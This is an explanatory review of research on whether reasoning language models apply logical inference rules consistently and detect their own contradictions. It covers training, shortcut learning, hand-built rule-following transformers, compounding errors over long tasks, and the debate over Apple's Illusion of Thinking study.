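# Whether reasoning models apply learned rules consistently and notice their own inconsistencies

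## Having a rule, applying it and noticing a contradiction

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one word or part of a word at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The first was OpenAI's o1, released in 2024. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts that such models have since won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, but have also failed at surprisingly simple tasks in many studies. Both the successes and the failures bear on whether a model that can state and use a rule of inference applies it every time, and whether it can tell when it has broken the rule.

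### How developers train a reasoning model

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its final answer. In 2022 researchers found that language models did better on simple logic and mathematics when the prompt contained worked examples, or just an instruction to think step by step. A reasoning model writes out its steps without being told to.

Training starts with text prediction on a large body of writing. Most developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program adjusts the network to make successful attempts more likely. When software can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this method differs from the older practice of training on human feedback because it needs no human ratings.

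The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually full account. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, had an experimental model called R1-Zero write 16 attempts at each question. A simple rule-based check gave points for a correct final answer and for a correct layout. The program then compared each attempt's reward r with the rewards of its group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

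Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1 point each, and the other 12 earn nothing. The right attempts get an advantage, A, of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, so training makes the network more likely to produce attempts like the right ones. After 10,400 such steps, R1-Zero's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek deliberately put no constraint on the reasoning itself. A chain of thought with a wrong step earns full marks if the final answer is correct. The check also scores each question separately, so a model gets no extra reward for giving consistent answers to related questions.

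### One rule and four arguments

An inference rule is a pattern that lets us draw a conclusion from premises. Modus ponens lets us conclude that the ground is wet from the premises "If it rains, the ground gets wet" and "It is raining." Modus tollens lets us conclude that it is not raining from the same if-then premise and "The ground is not wet." This works because the if-then premise is equivalent to its contrapositive, "If the ground is not wet, it is not raining."

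Two other arguments look similar but are invalid. "The ground is wet" does not imply "It is raining", because a sprinkler may have wet the ground. Inferring rain from wet ground is the fallacy of affirming the consequent (the consequent is the part after "then"). "It is not raining" does not imply "The ground is not wet" for the same reason.

Psychologists have long used these four forms to test people, and Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) use them to test models in *Logical subspace in LLMs*. The last column below shows roughly what share of people draw each conclusion when the content is abstract, such as letters and numbers on cards. These figures come from *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills* (Attridge and Inglis, 2013).

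| Form | Second premise | Conclusion | Valid? | People who draw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | It is raining | The ground is wet | Yes | 100% |
| Modus tollens | The ground is not wet | It is not raining | Yes | 60% |
| Affirming the consequent | The ground is wet | It is raining | No | 75% |
| Denying the antecedent | It is not raining | The ground is not wet | No | 55% |

There is little dispute that models can make a single inference like the one about rain. Reasoning models rarely make mistakes on the two valid forms when they are stated this plainly. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) gave four reasoning models 20 problems of each form and found near-perfect performance. Kean and Boix-Adsera found that two small models scored close to the maximum on all four forms without any chain of thought, even when invented words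 replaced the ordinary ones.

### Four abilities that can come apart

Stating a rule is the easiest ability to test, because a tester can ask the model to define modus ponens and read the reply. Applying the rule once means drawing the right conclusion from one pair of premises. Applying it consistently demands much more, because the rule holds for any subject matter, in any wording, and at any step of a long argument. Noticing a contradiction is a separate ability, and here it means that the model's output identifies a conflict between statements or withdraws one of them.

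Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can use the concepts they can define. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to recognise, produce and edit examples. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, the models still got about 40% of the production and editing tasks wrong. They also got a little more than a quarter of the yes/no recognition tasks wrong, where guessing would get half wrong. GPT-4o, for example, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then wrote lines that did not rhyme. The result shows that a correct definition is poor evidence that a model can use the concept. However, the study tested concepts rather than rules of inference, only one of the seven models (DeepSeek-R1) was a reasoning model, and all seven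 are now old.

*How We Detect Logical Inconsistencies* (Johnson-Laird, Legrenzi and Girotto) gives the standard definition of consistency, which is that a set of statements is consistent if there is at least one possible situation in which all of them are true. The statements "If it rains, the ground gets wet", "It is raining" and "The ground is not wet" are therefore inconsistent. Any two of them can be true together, so a reader who checks them only in pairs will miss the inconsistency.

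Checking statements for contradictions gets harder as their number grows. A hundred simple claims, each true or false, allow 2^100 combinations. Johnson-Laird and colleagues calculate that checking them all at a million per second would take over 40 quadrillion years. This is the worst case, and most real sets of claims are far easier to check, but it means that no person or machine can be expected to catch every contradiction in everything they accept.

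### Accurate but inconsistent, consistent but wrong

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. Consistency is agreement among its answers to logically related questions, whether or not the answers are correct.

Suppose a tester gives a model the premises "If it rains, the ground gets wet" and "The ground is not wet", then asks "Is it raining?" and "Is it true that it is not raining?" The correct answers are "no" and "yes". A model that answers "no" to both gets the first question right but contradicts itself, while one that answers "yes" and then "no" is consistent but gets both wrong.

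A model that correctly answers 180 of the 200 questions in 100 such pairs has an accuracy of 90%, wherever its 20 errors fall. Its consistency is 80% if the errors fall in 20 different pairs, because it contradicts itself in each of them, but 100% if they fall two to a pair, because it then never contradicts itself. A stricter measure, family consistency, is the share of groups in which a model answers the base question and every reformulation correctly. It is 80% in the first case and 90% in the second. In real models, the measured gap between accuracy and consistency can be large.

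Mancoridis and colleagues found something close to the consistent-but-wrong case in a second test. They had each model write an example (or a deliberate non-example) of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the text was an example. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04. Although R1 agreed with itself almost perfectly, it had misjudged nearly a quarter of the examples that other people supplied.

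Contradictions are useful to a tester for a simple reason. Correct answers never contradict one another, so if two answers do, at least one of them is wrong, and one can know this without knowing which. Agreement gives no such guarantee. (Much of the technical literature uses "self-consistency" for majority voting, which means sampling several answers to a single question and keeping the commonest. That is a different thing.)

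### The argument in numbered premises

The case for worry about reasoning models runs as follows.

1. Training fixes a model's behaviour only on the kinds of case that the training covered.
2. On other kinds of case, the behaviour may depart from the rule.
3. Someone who searches for such departures can find them.
4. The model may not notice them.

If all four hold, a model can pass every ordinary test of a rule and still break the rule, without any sign that it has done so, on a question chosen to make it fail.

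Read strictly, premise 1 is hard to deny, since any finite set of problems is compatible with many ways of answering all the others. People disagree about how far good behaviour carries over to new problems. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that that year's reasoning models still had trouble generalising, even on easy tasks. The blogger Sean Goedecke discusses a starker experiment, in which a model's step-by-step reasoning got markedly worse when a problem needed slightly more steps than the training examples had, or contained one meaningless extra symbol. He doubts that the experiment shows much, because it used a toy model, and reasoning in general may depend on a command of language that such models lack.

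Premise 2 is only a claim about what may happen, and premise 3 makes it important. A lapse that affects one question in a million will hardly trouble a user whose questions arrive roughly at random, but it matters a good deal if an opponent can try out thousands of questions and then choose which one to ask. Such a question is called a trap problem, meaning that somebody built or selected it so that the model's usual way of solving it leads to a wrong answer.

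Premise 4 is independent of the rest, because a model that errs often might still notice its errors, and one that rarely errs might not. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025) describes the failure to resolve conflicting premises as a structural limitation of current models, and argues that they need a separate stage to check the premises before any deduction starts. But DeepSeek-AI saw R1-Zero begin to re-examine its own steps during training, and suddenly use the word "wait" more often, though nobody had taught it to. Some checking can therefore emerge from a reward for right answers alone, but how much it catches needs to be measured.

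These premises often appear alongside a further claim, that removing the departures would reduce flexibility (using a rule differently where the context calls for it) or open-mindedness (readiness to give up an earlier conclusion). This claim needs separate treatment because it could be false even if all four premises are true.

Some departures from textbook logic are good sense. In classical logic, "2 + 2 does not equal 5" entails "If 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside", but almost nobody outside a logic class would accept this inference. The reasoning models that Ozeki and colleagues tested nearly always accepted it, and an instruction to judge by everyday intuition only partly changed this. However, the researchers based their labels for everyday good sense on their own judgment and the literature, without a large survey of ordinary speakers. The experiment also compared finished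 models, so it didn't test what else would change if a lapse were removed.

### Where people stand

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus has argued since at least 2012 that deep learning, the technique behind all these models, has no obvious way of performing logical inferences. In *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, he says the problem persists in systems sold as reasoners, citing a survey of reasoning failures. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University told Quanta Magazine that the models mostly do "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning, and that they probably do not learn the algorithm behind a procedure even when they reproduce its steps. Tal Linzen, of New York University and Google, wants a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

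Others expect training and scale to close the gap. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that well-known negative results from Apple researchers reflected a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. He is describing his employer's products, but the general trend has some independent support. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) planted errors in chains of thought and found that models with more pre-training recovered from more of them. The average correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of computing power was 0.76. This improvement bears on premises 2 and 4, but less on premise 3, because an opponent who searches for lapses can still exploit those that remain.

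Another reply is that people make similar mistakes. Three in four affirm the consequent, as the table shows, and education helps less than one would hope. Attridge and Inglis describe an earlier experiment in which 40 hours of training in the logic of "if" did not significantly improve performance on a standard set of puzzles, though they add that the puzzles may not measure conditional reasoning well. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) also cites a 1983 study in which people often accepted invalid arguments because they found the conclusions believable.

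People are also unreliable at spotting contradictions. Johnson-Laird and colleagues asked people whether several statements about a chair could all be true. When the first situation that came to mind fitted every statement, 97% of answers were correct. When it didn't and people had to think of another, 39% were correct. On problems designed to mislead, which required keeping track of what was false as well as what was true, 27% of answers were correct, compared with 86% on matched controls. The researchers suggest that people stay reasonably consistent by keeping their beliefs in separate compartments, which leaves conflicts between compartments in place.

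However, not every human "error" is a lapse. Someone who takes "If it rains, the ground gets wet" to mean "The ground gets wet if and only if it rains" is being consistent when they accept all four forms in the table. Someone who knows it is raining but declines to conclude that the ground is wet may be thinking of an awning that keeps it dry. *Development and necessary norms of reasoning* calls such exceptions disablers and notes that adults' acceptance of modus ponens depends on how much they take these exceptions into account.

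The comparison with humans is more reassuring if models fail the way people do. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work on people because human misunderstandings are few and regular. A student who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a teacher can find the mistake with a question or two. If a model's misunderstandings are more scattered, the same few questions will not reveal them.

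## How a network comes to hold an inference rule

Neural networks can hold simple if-then rules exactly. Researchers have worked out by hand the weights (the numbers inside a network that training normally adjusts) of small networks that follow such rules without error. Scattered mistakes on these rules therefore cannot be explained by a general inability of neural networks to hold an exact rule. The evidence on what networks learn through training is much more mixed.

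### What it means to follow if-then rules

Xue, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Logicbreaks*, give a precise definition of rule-following for rules of the form "If P and Q, then R", where P, Q and R are simple statements that are either true or false. Their example comes from the video game Minecraft, in which players make items out of other items. The recipes are:

- If I have a sheep, I can create wool.
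- If I have wool, I can create string.
- If I have a log, I can create a stick.
- If I have string and a stick, I can create a fishing rod.

The player starts with a sheep and a log, and for simplicity nothing gets used up. One step of reasoning means finding every rule whose conditions all hold and adding its conclusion to the known facts. If s is the set of known facts and each rule leads from a set of conditions α to a conclusion β, then

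Apply(s) = s, plus every β whose conditions α are all in s

Each addition is an instance of modus ponens. Repeating the step until nothing new appears is a standard algorithm called forward chaining.

| Step | Known before the step | Added by the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | sheep, log | wool, stick |
| 2 | sheep, log, wool, stick | string |
| 3 | sheep, log, wool, stick, string | fishing rod |

A fourth step would add nothing, so the procedure stops. The stick is ready after step 1, but the fishing rod can't be made until the string is ready.

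Xue and colleagues prove that a run is correct, meaning its steps match forward chaining, exactly when it has three properties: it never loses a known fact, it applies every rule whose conditions hold, and it adds only facts that an applicable rule produces. Any mistake on a problem of this kind must therefore involve a lost fact, a missed rule or an unsupported conclusion. A player who forgets the sheep loses a fact, one who has a log but never makes a stick misses a rule, and one who claims a fishing rod at step 1 draws an unsupported conclusion.

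The definition covers only a small part of logic. The rules contain no "all" or "some". If they did, applying every rule at once could produce infinitely many facts. Forward chaining also never uses modus tollens, because it only adds facts and never concludes that something is false.

### How one layer can carry out one step

Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads let every position in the text take in information from other positions, weighting some more than others. A feedforward block then transforms each position separately. Xue and colleagues prove that one layer with one attention head can carry out a step of forward chaining.

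Their construction represents the known facts as a row of 0s and 1s. If the order is sheep, wool, string, log, stick, fishing rod, the starting position is 100100. The rule for the fishing rod is a pair of rows, 001010 for its conditions and 000001 for its conclusion. The attention head selects the rules whose conditions hold and adds their conclusions to the current row. The network then appends the new row to its input and runs again, much as a reasoning model reads back the steps it has written.

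An item is available if it was available before or if at least one rule produces it, so the correct operation is a logical OR. Attention computes weighted sums instead. At step 2 of the example, the wool recipe applies again although the player already has wool, so the entry for wool becomes 1 + 1 = 2. The feedforward block then applies a cut-off that returns every entry to 0 or 1, which gives the same result as an OR.

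The cut-off also removes a small error that arises because attention gives every item in the input at least a little weight, including rules whose conditions do not hold. Larger network parameters can make this error negligible, but how large they must be depends on the length of the input. The designer therefore has to choose a maximum length in advance, and the proof does not cover longer inputs. As a rule of logic, modus ponens has no such limit. Xue and colleagues also show that specially crafted inputs can make a network violate each of the three properties.

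An earlier construction uses a separate layer for each step. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) set the weights of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, so that the first layer parses the problem and each later layer applies the rules once. They prove that a version with n layers can solve any problem in their test set that needs at most n − 2 steps. The standard 12-layer BERT with these weights solved every problem of up to ten steps. This network answers in a single pass, so its number of layers limits how many steps it can take, whereas the network that Xue and colleagues designed can reuse its one layer.

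### Near-perfect scores with a shortcut behind them

At first, networks seemed to learn such solutions from training alone. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, trained a relative of BERT on computer-generated puzzles. In a typical puzzle, Bob is big, big people are rough, and all rough people are green, and the model has to decide whether Bob is green. The model answered 99% of such questions correctly.

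A model trained on puzzles of up to three steps got 97.6% of the five-step questions right, but one trained on up to two steps got only 37.2%. On puzzles that crowd workers had rephrased in more natural English, a model trained on rephrased versions scored 98%, and one trained only on the originals scored 66%. Clark and colleagues claimed only that the model could reliably reproduce the answers of a formal reasoner, not that it was reasoning, and they left open what "reasoning" would mean for a neural network.

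Zhang and colleagues then designed a test to distinguish a learned rule from a good imitation. They wrote two programs that generate the same type of puzzle. One picks facts and rules at random and works out which statements follow from them. The other assigns true or false to each statement at random and then picks facts and rules that fit. Both programs can produce every puzzle of this type, but in different proportions. The researchers trained BERT on puzzles from one program and tested it on puzzles from both. Each full dataset contained 560,000 puzzles. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

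| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 3 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Truth values first | 99.8 | 96.0 | 57.3 |
| Truth values first | Truth values first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| Truth values first | Rules first | 97.3 | 54.2 | 69.2 |

Whether an inference is valid doesn't depend on which program generated the puzzle, so a model that had learned the rule should have scored about the same on puzzles from both programs. Training on a mixture of the two did not solve the problem. The model again did well on the mixture, but its score on six-step puzzles dropped to 55.2% when the researchers slightly altered the second program.

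The model had learned statistical cues, and Zhang and colleagues identified one of them as the number of rules in the puzzle. In the rules-first data, the correct answer was "true" for about half of the puzzles with 38 rules but for 92.7% of those with 80 rules. Puzzles with many rules will tend to have more true answers in almost any collection, because adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer.

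To check that the model was using this cue, the researchers rebalanced the training data so that the number of rules no longer predicted the answer (for puzzles with up to 80 rules). The new model's score on six-step puzzles from the other program rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. This is good evidence that the cue had hurt performance, but the new score also suggests that other cues remained. Removing several cues at once quickly becomes impractical because it takes so much data. Even for a single combination of values, balancing the number of facts required at least 5.5 times as much data. Also balancing the average length of the rules raised this to 20 times, and adding the number of rules raised it to about 56 times.

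### Why "can represent" does not mean "will learn"

BERT failed to learn a procedure that it could demonstrably represent. A network can represent a rule if some setting of its weights would make it follow the rule. Training starts from some other setting and makes many small adjustments, each meant to reduce errors on the training examples, rather than searching through all the settings for the one that follows the rule.

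Learning a crude cue reduces a network's errors immediately. On rules-first puzzles with 80 rules, for example, a model that always answered "true" would be right more than nine times out of ten. An exact procedure has several parts that must work together, so learning only some of them may bring little benefit. And once a collection of cues gets nearly every training example right, few errors remain to push the network towards the exact rule. According to Premise 1 of the argument for worry, training fixes behaviour only on the kinds of case it covers. Here the training data could in principle contain any puzzle, yet changing the proportions of different puzzles was enough to expose the difference between the cues and the exact rule.

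However, this doesn't prove that networks can't learn a rule. Xue and colleagues trained small transformers on rules and facts written as rows of 0s and 1s. Networks of the size their construction needs could learn to apply the rules with high accuracy, while smaller ones often struggled. Also, the model Zhang and colleagues studied is now very old and had to answer without writing intermediate steps.

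### Newer models on easier problems

Ariyani, Bouraoui and colleagues, in *There's No Such Thing as Simple Reasoning for LLMs*, repeated the test with newer models and much easier problems that need at most three steps. They trained eight open models on 100,000 problems and tested them on problems built by methods like those of Zhang and colleagues. On the hardest problems, Llama-3.2-3B scored 97.2% when the problems were built by the method used in training, but 68.8% when they were built by the truth-values-first method. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 96.4% to 73.3%. The drop is not inevitable, since Llama-3.1-8B scored 97.6% with the training method and 98.0% with the truth-values-first method.

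Yet even Llama-3.1-8B depended on features unrelated to logic. Its accuracy fell when the researchers repeated some of the premises, and by up to 14% when they moved the plain facts to the start of the list. Training on more varied examples reduced both effects, but varying the position of the facts also made the model worse on some of the hardest test problems. This looks more like the model replacing one set of cues with another than learning the rule.

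The same study contains the best evidence on the other side. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, without any training on these problems, scored between 98% and 100% on every test set. This could be because o3-mini writes out its reasoning, while the specially trained models had to answer immediately, or because it is probably a stronger model. Writing out steps was not enough by itself, since a small Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's reasoning got only 47.6% of the hardest truth-values-first problems right, which is no better than guessing.

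Larger problems are harder even for reasoning models. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, asked models whether a list of either-or statements could all be true together. In one family of problems, the right answer is always "no" because the statements contradict each other. GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, answered 91.7% of these correctly with 5 statements and 40.0% with 100. Qwen3-Next fell less, from 100% to 76.7%. A simple, fast algorithm solves these problems at any size, so the models evidently do not carry out anything like it reliably. But we cannot tell from a low score on long problems whether a model lacks the rule or applies it correctly most of the time and makes a mistake at some step.

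### When training does recover a missing rule

Under the right conditions, a network can learn a rule even for cases where training gives it no direct examples. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, trained two-layer transformers to predict how a row of 0s and 1s changes over time. In the simplest case, a cell's next value is 1 if an odd number of 1s appear among the cell and its two neighbours, and 0 otherwise. Three cells can form eight patterns. Gray hid one of them by not scoring the network's predictions for that pattern during training.

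This makes guessing by similarity fail. Suppose the hidden pattern is 110, whose correct output is 0. The three patterns that differ from it by a single digit (010, 100 and 111) all have output 1. Gray proves that several standard methods of predicting from similar cases must get the hidden pattern wrong.

The network had to predict four rows in succession. A wrong guess about the hidden pattern in one row spoiled later predictions in nearby cells, which did count towards its score. Two rows are mathematically enough to determine the missing output, but after 50 passes through the data, 8 of 80 training runs had recovered it. When Gray trained for 220 passes on patterns that had failed at first, 47 of 60 runs succeeded. A rule that looks at five cells instead of three gives the network more visible patterns to learn from. With such a rule, all ten runs succeeded even though eight patterns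 were hidden, but none of the ten did when the network predicted only one row.

Premise 1 therefore needs careful reading, because a case can be missing from the training examples and still be determined by them if other answers depend on it. We can't tell from this result how often that happens in practice. The networks were tiny, many runs on the simplest rule failed, and the paper is a preprint by a single author at the company Kortical. Gray claims to have shown only that transformers can do this, and leaves open when it occurs in large language models.

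Something similar might happen in a reasoning model, where a reward for the final answer also depends on intermediate steps that nobody scores. But the words in a chain of thought are discrete, which may matter. In Gray's successful runs, the network passed graded probabilities from one row to the next, so the training signal could flow smoothly back through every row. When Gray rounded the predictions to 0 or 1 between rows, only one run in ten succeeded on the five-cell rule. A second experiment, with chains of operations on small numbers, did work with ordinary training on written steps, and removing the steps roughly halved the accuracy. But its training examples supplied correct steps for the network to copy, which a reward for the final answer does not.

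### Looking inside the network

Test scores can only suggest whether a model has a general rule, so some researchers examine the model's internal computation. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies two Qwen3 models, a Llama model and a Mistral model on 11 kinds of logical rule. A typical prompt gives the facts "A is true" and "B is false", defines C as "not A or not B", and asks for C. The answer is "true", but it would be "false" if B were true.

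The researchers ran a model on both versions and copied part of its internal activity from one run into the other. If this moved the answer back towards the original, that part of the network carried information the answer depended on. They also replaced parts of the activity with an average value to see which parts the model needed. The facts mattered most in the early layers, the definition of C in the middle layers and the question in the late layers. All four models showed this order on one-step and two-step problems, and the order held when the definition came before the facts. This suggests that the models use a common procedure for many rules rather than a separate one for each.

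However, the analysis used only pairs of prompts on which the model answered both versions correctly, so it describes how the models succeed but not how they fail, and failures were common. Qwen3-8B answered 87.0% of the original prompts correctly but got both versions right only 75.4% of the time. When the definition came before the facts, these figures fell to 74.2% and 53.9%, although the logic was unchanged. The Llama and Mistral models got both versions right in only 35% to 40% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. The models also had to answer immediately, so the study provides little evidence about what a reasoning model can do with a chain of thought.

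### Stating a rule and using it

A network can also learn to describe a rule without learning to use it. Mancoridis and colleagues found models that defined concepts well but misapplied them, and call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the same name. They define a keystone as a set of questions that a person could answer correctly only by understanding the concept. A model has Potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone questions correctly but misinterprets the concept elsewhere.

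An obvious remedy is to ask for more than a definition. Mancoridis and colleagues counted a model as having passed only if it also classified several examples correctly. Models that passed this stricter test were only modestly more likely to get ten further questions right. Longer exams therefore help a little, but a pass still doesn't show as much about a model as it would about a person.

The researchers also devised an automatic test that needs no human examples. A model that has answered a question correctly writes five related questions, answers them, and later grades its own answers. To catch models that approve everything, they also had each model write and grade slightly wrong answers. Across nine models, the grades were wrong or inconsistent about 31% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The rate was 33% for the two small OpenAI reasoning models tested, o1-mini and o3-mini.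 But o3-mini was almost perfectly consistent in the simpler test of whether a model recognises its own examples of a concept.

Mancoridis and colleagues regard the 31% as a lower bound, because a model may also approve answers that are wrong. This is reasonable if the invented questions are clear and the deliberately wrong answers really are wrong. When a model disagrees with its own answer, the mistake may be in the answer or in the model's judgment of it. In one of their examples, Claude correctly said that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejected that answer.

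A well-known case from arithmetic is closer to rule-following. *Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang 2025, a different Zhang) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 correctly described how to compare two decimals, even using 9.9 and 9.11 as its example, but chose 9.11 when asked directly which was greater. The paper attributes this to next-word prediction, which trains a model on descriptions of procedures and on their results, but doesn't train it to use the descriptions to produce the results. This is plausible, although reinforcement learning might help, since it rewards correct answers rather than descriptions of how to get them.

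But the paper also argues that the feedforward parts of a transformer cannot carry out exact symbolic operations, whatever their weights. This general claim is hard to reconcile with the networks that Xue and colleagues and the earlier Zhang team designed, which apply if-then rules exactly within their limits. The paper predicts that reasoning models will face similar constraints, but it did not test them.

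## Why a learned rule misfires over many steps

A model that has learned a rule can still fail on a long problem by misapplying it once. Even if such errors are extremely rare, the model can get most long problems wrong, because one wrong step is often enough to make the result wrong.

### How rare errors compound

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of earlier steps, and never repairs a mistake. The probability of n correct steps in a row is then p^n.

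The Tower of Hanoi shows how quickly this number can fall. The puzzle has three pegs, with disks stacked on the first and the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, the player must first move all the others to the middle peg, then move them all again once the largest is on the third peg. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so n disks need at least 2^n − 1 moves.

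| Disks | Moves | Success if p = 0.999 | Success if p = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically none | 4% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | practically none | practically none |

A model that errs once in 10,000 moves solves nine out of ten puzzles with 10 disks and practically none with 20. Most of that drop occurs between 10 and 15 disks, although the model's reliability on each move never changes. Premise 3 of the argument for worry assumes an opponent who hunts for lapses, but a long enough task makes the opponent unnecessary because it gives a rare lapse thousands of chances to occur.

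The same arithmetic can be encouraging. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the number of steps H at which the success rate drops to a chosen level s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of one half, the task length H is about 69 steps when the per-step accuracy p is 99%, 690 when it is 99.9% and 6,900 when it is 99.99%. Improving per-step accuracy by less than one percentage point can therefore let a model complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

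Both assumptions behind p^n can fail. A model may correct a mistake in its chain of thought, which makes long tasks easier than the formula predicts. An early mistake may also make later ones more likely, which makes long tasks harder than predicted. The effect of a mistake also depends on the task. A player can undo a legal but pointless move in the Tower of Hanoi, but a wrong number in a running total makes every later total wrong unless someone corrects it.

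### Lapses in a memory of one digit

The error rates in the table are invented, but Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) measured real lapses in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, using about the simplest task that requires memory. The network reads a series of instructions, each followed by a 0 or a 1. "Write" means store the digit, and "ignore" means skip it. After "read", the network must produce the digit it stored most recently, so the correct continuation of "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read" is 0. A network that gets this wrong has lost a known fact, which is one of the three ways forward chaining can go wrong.

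A transformer with two layers can represent this task exactly. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of 512 symbols, in which an average of 80% of the instructions were "ignore". On new sequences of the same type, the networks could appear to have learned the task perfectly. The researchers then tested them on sparse sequences (98% "ignore"), where a digit often has to be retained over a long gap, and on dense sequences (10% "ignore"), where the stored digit keeps changing. Any of these sequences could have appeared in training, but most were very unlikely to.

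The transformers made scattered errors on both types. The error rate varied widely between networks that differed only in their random starting point and training order, and even between moments in a single training run. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward, made no errors in any of 100 runs, with a twentieth of the training data. The task is thus easy for an LSTM to learn exactly, but seemingly not for a transformer.

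Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers while looking for a way to eliminate these errors. Many of their attempts used regularisation, which discourages a network from settling on fragile solutions, for example by randomly switching off parts of it during training or penalising it for spreading its attention thinly. The best techniques cut the error rate by a factor of ten or more, but none reliably removed the errors, and a setting that helped on sparse sequences often did little for dense ones. Adding sparse and dense sequences to the training data worked far better, though only 6 of 25 networks trained this way made no detected errors in the tests. This approach also requires the developer to know in advance which rare cases matter.

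The researchers propose more than one cause, all in the attention mechanism. As in the hand-built network of Xue and colleagues, some attention goes to the wrong positions, and the share increases as the sequence gets longer unless the network's parameters grow. Sharper attention reduces this dilution, but the sharpened heads sometimes concentrated on the wrong "write" instruction.

Liu and colleagues suspect that such lapses, which they call attention glitches, cause some of the reasoning errors of full-size language models. They found that models with around ten billion parameters also made rare mistakes on a version of the task written in words, and that these became more frequent as the sequences grew longer. They say confirming their suspicion was beyond the scope of the study. They also didn't test chain of thought, which should help because writing down intermediate results reduces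 how far back the model has to remember.

### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known evidence that reasoning models break down on long problems comes from Apple. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four puzzles that could be made larger or smaller without changing the rules. A program checked every move and accepted any legal route to the goal as a solution.

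| Puzzle | Goal | Rough size at which models collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another peg | 8 or 9 disks (255 or 511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap red and blue pieces on a line with one empty space, without moving backwards | 4 pieces of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Take actors and their agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
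| Blocks World | Rearrange stacked blocks into a given order | 30 blocks |

The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On small puzzles, versions of Claude and DeepSeek that did not write out their reasoning did as well as or better than the reasoning versions. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles. On large puzzles, both solved almost none.

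The models' chains of thought grew with the size of the puzzle up to about the point where accuracy collapsed. They then got shorter, although most models were still well below their token limits. The drop in length was largest in o3-mini.

In a further experiment, Shojaee and colleagues put a solution procedure in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. Performance still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They found this surprising, since following a procedure should take much less work than inventing one. The Tower of Hanoi result is a serious finding because the procedure specifies every move. The Checker Jumping result is weaker evidence because the procedure was a search that tries possible moves and backs out of dead ends, so the model still had to find the solution.

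### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Replies to the Apple paper appeared within days. One was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Claude Opus. Lawsen correctly pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. A three-seat boat cannot get six or more pairs across safely, yet the original study counted every failure on such puzzles against the models. The revised Apple paper keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, and its defence is that the models already failed with three pairs.

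Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of space, or stopped because the answer was getting too long. One output on the Tower of Hanoi ended, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". At about ten tokens (words or parts of words) per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for at most 12 disks. However, Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed before nine disks, well within the limit. Shojaee and colleagues add that on eight-disk puzzles the first illegal move typically came at around move 40 or 50 out of 255, so these answers contained errors and didn't merely stop early.

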